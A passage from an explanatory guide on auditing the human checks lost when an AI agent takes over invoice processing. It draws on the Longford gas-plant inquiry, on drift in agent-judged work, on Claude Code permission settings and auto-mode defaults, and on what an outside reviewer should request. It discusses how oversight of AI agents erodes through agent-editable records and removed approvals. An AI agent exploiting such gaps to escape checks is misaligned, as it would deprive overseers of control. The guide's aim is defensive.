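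The Commission concluded that regular monitoring by qualified engineers would, in all likelihood, have identified warning signs such as low temperatures and high liquid levels. Esso had told the Commission that the move was irrelevant, because engineers could see the plant's data from Melbourne and the plant manager was an engineer. But the computer system supplying that data covered only about 30% of the instruments in the part of the plant that exploded, and the manager was away that day. Operators had also grown so used to certain alarms that they treated them as a nuisance.

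The Commission's main finding was that Esso had failed to give its employees the knowledge to deal with what happened. Their training was inadequate, and they had no current procedure for a loss of oil flow. The Commission did not conclude that transferring the engineers caused the explosion. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet that wanted the Commission to put more blame on cost-cutting, the Commission said that Esso's cost control, including the transfer, "may have been a contributing factor". It could not establish a more direct link. Longford is good evidence that a company can lose a check by moving people who keep their jobs, but weaker evidence that engineers on site would have prevented this accident.

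The Commission was more definite about a missing hazard study. Esso's 1994 risk assessment left out low temperatures and loss of flow because the company expected a more detailed study to cover them the following year. Esso budgeted for that study every year from 1995 to 1998 but never did it. The invented company could make the same mistake if its interviewer skips bank details, expecting the log analysis to cover them, while the analyst expects the interviews to cover them. For each part of the process, the company should record which method was supposed to cover it and confirm that someone did the work.

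An outdated Esso manual had told operators to shut down part of the process if the oil stopped flowing, but the documents in force in 1998 did not. A company that replaces its manuals should look for instructions that have disappeared, as well as people who have left.

### How an inventory goes out of date

Even a complete inventory describes the workflow on a particular date. The company should reopen the relevant entries when something changes:

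| Change | How it can make an entry wrong | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New permissions | The agent can now edit delivery notes, so matching them proves less | Look again at every check that relies on a record the agent can edit |
| A new model | The new model flags different invoices from the old one | Repeat the replay test |
| Wider scope | The agent starts handling staff expenses, which another clerk used to read | Draw the old and new workflows for expenses |
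| Staff turnover | The new warehouse supervisor doesn't know that they can hold a payment | Tell them, and ask what their predecessor did |

Staff turnover is the easiest of these to miss, because the organisation chart stays the same. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* notes that even an apparently static organisation changes, for instance as its workforce ages.

Some entries become wrong gradually. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to a coding agent's permissions can accumulate, and how the agent's own work can become the standard for judging its later work. As the agent writes more of a company's code and tests, any mistakes it makes consistently start to look normal.

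The same could happen with invoices. Suppose a rule holds any bill that is a third above the average of the supplier's last twelve. If the cleaning firm raises its monthly bill by 4% every month, it will go from €14,000 to about €22,400 in a year without triggering the rule, because each payment raises the average. The clerk might have noticed the steady increase. The company can prevent this by also comparing each bill with the contract price or with a fixed average from before the agent was deployed.

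### Settings and defaults that remove approvals

A user can also remove a decision point by changing a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, users can write allow-rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

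25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment where a mistake would do little harm, so we can't tell how many useful checks they removed. But an organisation whose inventory lists "the developer approves each command" as a check could easily be wrong about many of its developers.

The supplier can change the settings too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check replaces most permission requests. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans. It did not change any default that users or administrators had pinned. On the Enterprise plan, auto mode was initially optional, and Anthropic promised to email administrators before making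 it the default.

So a small firm on the Team plan that had never set a default could have lost its human approvals without deciding to. Its written procedure would still require a developer to approve each command, and it would still employ the same developers.

The change may well have made that firm safer, since the automated check blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did in Anthropic's experiment. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any code, so it restored a check that some users had removed. But the firm should still know about the change, because automated and human approval can miss different things, and a client or auditor may be relying on human approval. Garner Health, by contrast, made the decision itself, using its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Administrators can also use those settings to choose another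 default or turn auto mode off.

The invented company should lock its important settings centrally wherever the supplier allows it. Once a month, someone should export the live settings, compare them with the inventory, and submit a harmless test invoice with new bank details to confirm that the payment stops. The same person should read the supplier's update notices, because otherwise an email about a new default may sit unread in an administrator's inbox.

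### What an outside reviewer should ask for

People who have planned a change find it hard to judge it objectively, so HSE recommends having independent experts review the plans. At the invented company, the outside reviewer could be an auditor or a manager from another department. They should ask for:

1. **The original lists from each method.** With these, the reviewer can check the matching and recalculate the estimate of missing checks.
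2. **The evidence for five entries.** The reviewer should choose the entries, since the company would naturally pick its best ones.
3. **The live settings.** These should include the number of exceptions to the agent's permissions and how old each one is, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest. A thief could use some of this information, so the reviewer should keep it confidential.
4. **A private conversation with someone who did the old job.** The reviewer can ask what they used to catch and then look for it in the inventory.
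5. **Results for the replacements.** These include how many planted errors each one catches, and a recent case in which a person changed the outcome.
6. **The name of the person who can stop the agent.** *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* also recommends setting specific failure thresholds at which an organisation must withdraw a system. For the invented company, one might be any payment to an account that nobody had confirmed.

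Some organisations will make an inventory only to show that they have one. The outside reviewer can look for several signs of this, though each could have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Every entry is also in the control register | The company added the implicit checks to the register after finding them |
| Every removed check has a replacement | The checks that the company decided to drop are on another list |
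| No entry says "unknown" or records a conflict | The process is very simple |
| Nobody has changed an entry since the launch | Nothing relevant has changed, which the live settings and staff list should confirm |
| The same unfinished task appears every year | Something more urgent came up each time |

The reviewer should be least patient with the last explanation, given that Esso budgeted for a study for four years and never did it. If several of these signs appear together, the reviewer should choose an old invoice that the clerk stopped and ask the company to show what would stop it today. Someone can then run a copy of that invoice through the live system, with the final payment blocked, to check the company's answer.
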